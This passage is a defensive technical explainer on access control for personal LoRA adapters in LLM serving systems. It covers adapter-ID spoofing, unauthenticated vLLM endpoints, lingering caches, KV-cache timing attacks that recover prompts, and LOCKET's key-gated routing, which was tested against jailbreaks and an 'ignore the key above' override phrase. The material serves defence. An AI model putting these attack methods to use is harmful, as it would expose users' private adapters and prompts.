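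*Punica* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar system for a cluster of GPUs. Copying an adapter from main memory to a GPU takes about 2 milliseconds, while generating one token takes about 30, so users hardly notice the swap. *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (2025) describes a system that spreads adapters over the main memory of many servers and reassigns them as their popularity changes. Deleting an adapter from such a pool means clearing it from every machine that still holds a copy.

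Punica and S-LoRA are designed to save memory and time. Punica's goals are to keep scarce graphics cards busy, batch requests for different adapters, and generate tokens quickly. S-LoRA's admission control drops requests when the server is too busy to answer in time, regardless of who sent them. A Punica request contains an adapter's identifier and a prompt. That is reasonable for a component behind a provider's own login system, but the provider still has to decide who may use which identifier.

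### Following one request

Suppose Anna, who is user 4821, asks her assistant to write an email. The server first authenticates her. If it checks only an API key that the whole app shares, it can verify that the request came from the app but not that it came from Anna.

The safe way for the server to find Anna's adapter is to take her user number from the login session and look up the adapter in the provider's own database. In the usual interface, however, the client puts the adapter's name in the request's "model" field, as vLLM's *LoRA Adapters* explains. If the names follow user numbers and the server doesn't check ownership, Ben can change 4822 to 4821 and talk to Anna's personalised model. Random names are harder to guess, but vLLM's list of available models includes the name and storage location of every loaded adapter.

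The permission check considers the user, the adapter and the requested action. It is needed even if the lookup is safe, because Anna may have let a colleague use her adapter but not download it. The check has to happen before the request joins the queue. S-LoRA uses the queue to predict which adapters the next batch will need and loads them early, so an unauthorised request could make the server load Anna's adapter even if a later check rejects it.

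Li and colleagues' attested service runs a single fixed adapter, and they leave the question of who may load others to future work. They suggest switching between adapters from different owners and checking which one is in memory and which one produced each answer.

vLLM has optional plugins, called resolvers, that fetch and load an adapter the first time someone requests it by name. In vLLM's example for Amazon's S3 storage, the resolver receives the names of the base model and the adapter but not the user's identity, so it can't check whether the user owns the adapter. It inserts the requested adapter name into the storage path and downloads whatever is there.

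Storage credentials are a further risk. When vLLM runs on several machines through the Ray framework, it can copy almost all of the main process's environment variables to the other machines by default. If these include a cloud-storage key with read access to every adapter, an intruder on any of the machines can use it.

If an earlier mistake lets a user request another user's package, decryption can catch it because the authentication tag won't match. But if the server takes the user number from the adapter name in the request instead of the login session, Ben can pass this check too by giving a false name.

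While the model runs, the batching software must track which adapter applies to each row of the batch. A wrong index would apply Anna's adapter to Ben's request, and the answer would look normal.

The server should clear the adapter from memory after use. S-LoRA stores adapters and other temporary data in one pool of memory, divided into pages. Marking a page as free lets the software reuse it, but the adapter's numbers stay there until something overwrites them.

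Copies on disk last longer. NVIDIA's Dynamo, a system for running models across many machines, downloads adapters to a local cache folder, which is ~/.cache/dynamo_loras by default, according to NVIDIA's *LoRA Adapters*. The guide gives a command for unloading an adapter from the running model but none for deleting the cached file, so Anna's adapter could still be on the disk after the server has unloaded it. If only the cloud storage encrypts the files, this cached copy is in plaintext.

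The operator can point Dynamo's cache at an in-memory folder, exclude it from backups, and delete each file after use. Dynamo then has to download Anna's file again for the next session, but it is only 3.4 MB.

### What vLLM's settings protect

vLLM can load and unload adapters while it is running, but only if the operator turns this on with two separate settings. vLLM's *Security* describes run-time loading as "not a secure operation" and warns against enabling it on a server that untrusted clients can reach. Operators who need it should let only trusted administrators use the loading and unloading addresses.

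The same API key that lets a client chat also lets it load and unload adapters once the operator has enabled those operations. A client could unload Anna's adapter or, with vLLM's in-place option, replace it with another file under the same name.

The key also covers only part of the server. As of October 2026, vLLM requires it for addresses that begin with /v1, /v2, /inference or /cohere. The address /invocations gives access to the same functions for running the model but requires no key, so someone who can reach the server and knows an adapter's name could probably use the adapter there without the key. The address /update_weights, which can change the model itself, doesn't require the key either.

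Operators of older versions should check the documentation for their release. vLLM's documentation for release 0.26.0 listed only the first three prefixes. It also listed one address under /inference both as protected by the key and as accessible without it, so operators of that release should test that address.

vLLM recommends a reverse proxy, a program that receives all outside requests and forwards only those to approved addresses. The proxy can also authenticate users, limit their requests and keep a log. For a personal-adapter service, it should remove any adapter name that the client sent and insert the one from the provider's database.

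vLLM provides no isolation between customers who share one running copy of the program. It suggests giving each customer a separate copy and putting a gateway in front. A separate copy for every user would need another 16 GB base model per person, which defeats the purpose of small adapters. A personal-adapter service therefore depends heavily on the gateway.

### Keeping cached attention state apart

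For each token, attention computes two lists of numbers called a key and a value (this key is unrelated to encryption). The server stores them in a KV cache so it doesn't have to recompute them for every new token. It can also reuse them when a later request starts with the same text, which is called prefix caching.

The lists depend on the adapter, so the same sentence produces different numbers for Anna and Ben. vLLM's local cache keeps each adapter's entries separate, but some services add a second cache that many servers share. In *Preserving Provenance in Shared KV Caches for LLM Serving*, Song, Cao and colleagues (2026) found that three connectors between vLLM and such caches looked up entries by the text and basic facts about the model, but not by adapter or user.

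They tested the effect with two adapters trained to give opposite labels to short reviews. When one adapter received the other's cached state, its accuracy fell from 94% to 64%, and the software reported no error. With an English and a French adapter, 25 of 30 answers changed. These tests used vLLM 0.9.2, a much older release than 0.26.0, but the check of the connectors' code covered a current version.

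A name alone can't identify an adapter, because a provider may retrain the adapter and keep the name. The newer release of SGLang, another serving program, separates adapters by name and location. When Song and colleagues replaced an adapter's weights without changing its name or location, the new version still received cached state from the old one. They fixed this by including a fingerprint of the adapter's contents in the cache lookup. Across their tests, adding the missing information changed response times by at most 0.34 milliseconds.

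Timing attacks are the other reason to separate the cache. An attacker sends a guess at someone else's prompt and measures how long the first token takes. A fast response suggests that the server already had that text in its cache. In a test with vLLM 0.26.0, Addagada (*Governing the KV Cache*, 2026) measured 150 milliseconds for a new prompt of about 2,100 tokens and 33 milliseconds for a cached one.

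Addagada reviews three published attacks, PromptPeek, EarlyBird and InputSnatch. The attacks recover or identify prompts, not adapter weights, because a cache hit shows only that two texts begin the same way. Exposing prompts can still be harmful. Under realistic limits, InputSnatch recovered the disease from structured medical prompts 62% of the time. Checking a single guess, such as one account number in a known template, can take one request.

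The usual defence is a salt, a secret value that the server mixes into the cache lookup so that only requests with the same salt can share entries. vLLM supports salts but leaves them off by default, and recommends long random values rather than user names. The salt also has to reach any shared cache. Song and colleagues bypassed vLLM's salt through a connector that ignored it, and identified the victim's prompt among 100 candidates 93% of the time.

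Giving each user a separate salt normally slows a service down, because users can no longer share the cached state of a common system prompt. But if Anna and Ben use personal adapters, their cached states differ anyway, so separate salts prevent little sharing that would have been correct.

Adapter weights can also leak when customers run their own adapters and send internal states to a base model that someone else operates. *Symbiosis* (2025) explains that the operator can compare a matrix's input and output with the result after the customer has added the adapter's part. In the greeting example, the input is (1, 2), the base model's scores are (3, 4) and the total is (5, 3), so the operator can tell that the adapter added (2, −1). Repeating this with one more input, such as (2, 1), is enough to work out all of BA. *Symbiosis* proposes hiding the states with noise. One option, preparing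 several noise values in advance, resembles the reused masks that Saini and colleagues broke.

### Choosing the adapter with a secret token

*Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing*, from October 2026, describes LOCKET, a system that checks permission inside the model. It has a "revealing" adapter trained on the original private data and a "defended" adapter trained on a masked or noised version. A private tokenizer turns the secret, a string of 20 letters and digits, into a single token at the start of the prompt.

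1. The base model processes the prompt without any adapter.
2. A small network, the router, reads the internal state at the secret token's position and chooses an adapter.
3. The software removes the secret token and generates the answer with that adapter. Without a valid token, it uses the defended one.

Each token in these models attends only to earlier tokens, so later text in the prompt, such as "ignore the key above", cannot change the state that the router uses to make its choice.

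The router chose correctly for all 3,922 test prompts, which included damaged keys, jailbreak attempts and valid keys in the wrong position. In a second test, the researchers put each of the 128,259 vocabulary tokens in the first position, and only the secret token unlocked the revealing adapter. They then generated 15,000 texts from a model trained on court cases and searched them for personal details from the training data. They found 46 such details with the right key and three with a wrong one.

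The routing step added less than 4% to the total response time. But it runs before the first token and made up 42% to 50% of the wait for that token. For a single request to a model with one billion weights, that was 22 of 44 milliseconds. Processing only the start of the prompt keeps the routing time at about 18 milliseconds, however long the prompt is.

An ordinary program can compare a key with a stored value exactly, without a neural network, so LOCKET's advantage over a normal permission check is unclear. LOCKET also suits a few access levels better than millions of users. For the smallest model tested, the router's last layer needs about 1,000 weights per adapter, so ten million personal adapters would need about ten billion weights, eight times as many as the base model has.

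LOCKET controls only requests that go through the server. The revealing adapter is an ordinary LoRA file, so a thief can load it on the base model without the router. LOCKET's threat model excludes attackers who have the adapter's weights. A stolen key also works until the operator revokes it by updating the router.

### Running, exporting and deleting

Permission to use an adapter shouldn't include permission to download it. A provider needs at least four separate rights.

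| Right | Who needs it | What a thief could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Run | The owner, every day | Question the personalised model within the server's limits |
| Export | The owner, rarely | Copy the file and question it elsewhere without limits |
| Delete | The owner and the provider's deletion software | Destroy the adapter |
| Load or replace | The serving software and a few administrators | Change how the assistant behaves |

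An everyday login session should carry only the first right. For an export, the provider can require a fresh login, notify the owner's other devices, and wait a day before releasing the file.

Deleting an adapter should immediately stop it from running. The provider can keep the encrypted file for a few days in case the request was a mistake or came from a thief, as long as the owner knows about the delay. The deletion software also has to clear memory, disk caches and cached attention state on every server that used the adapter.

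The log should record the user, the adapter and its version, the action, the server and the time. Requests pass through the proxy, but an administrator can copy files from a cache folder without using it, so the storage system and the key service need their own logs. Loads without a matching request are harder to spot when S-LoRA loads adapters early or adapters stay in memory between requests, so the log entry for each load should include the number of the request that caused it.

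These logs needn't include the conversation text. They still show when someone uses their assistant, so the provider should delete them after a fixed period. But if that period is 30 days, a theft that goes unnoticed for two months may leave no evidence. The provider should delete cached adapters much sooner, perhaps a few minutes after the last request.

Strict export rules conflict with a user's wish to take the adapter elsewhere. The file may reflect months of corrections and feedback, so a provider that never releases it makes leaving harder. But once the user has downloaded the file, the provider can't limit its use, revoke access or delete the copy.

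If the base model is closed, an exported adapter is of little use to Anna. Her conversation history would help her more, because another company could train a new adapter on it. Exporting the history needs the same fresh login, notification and delay.
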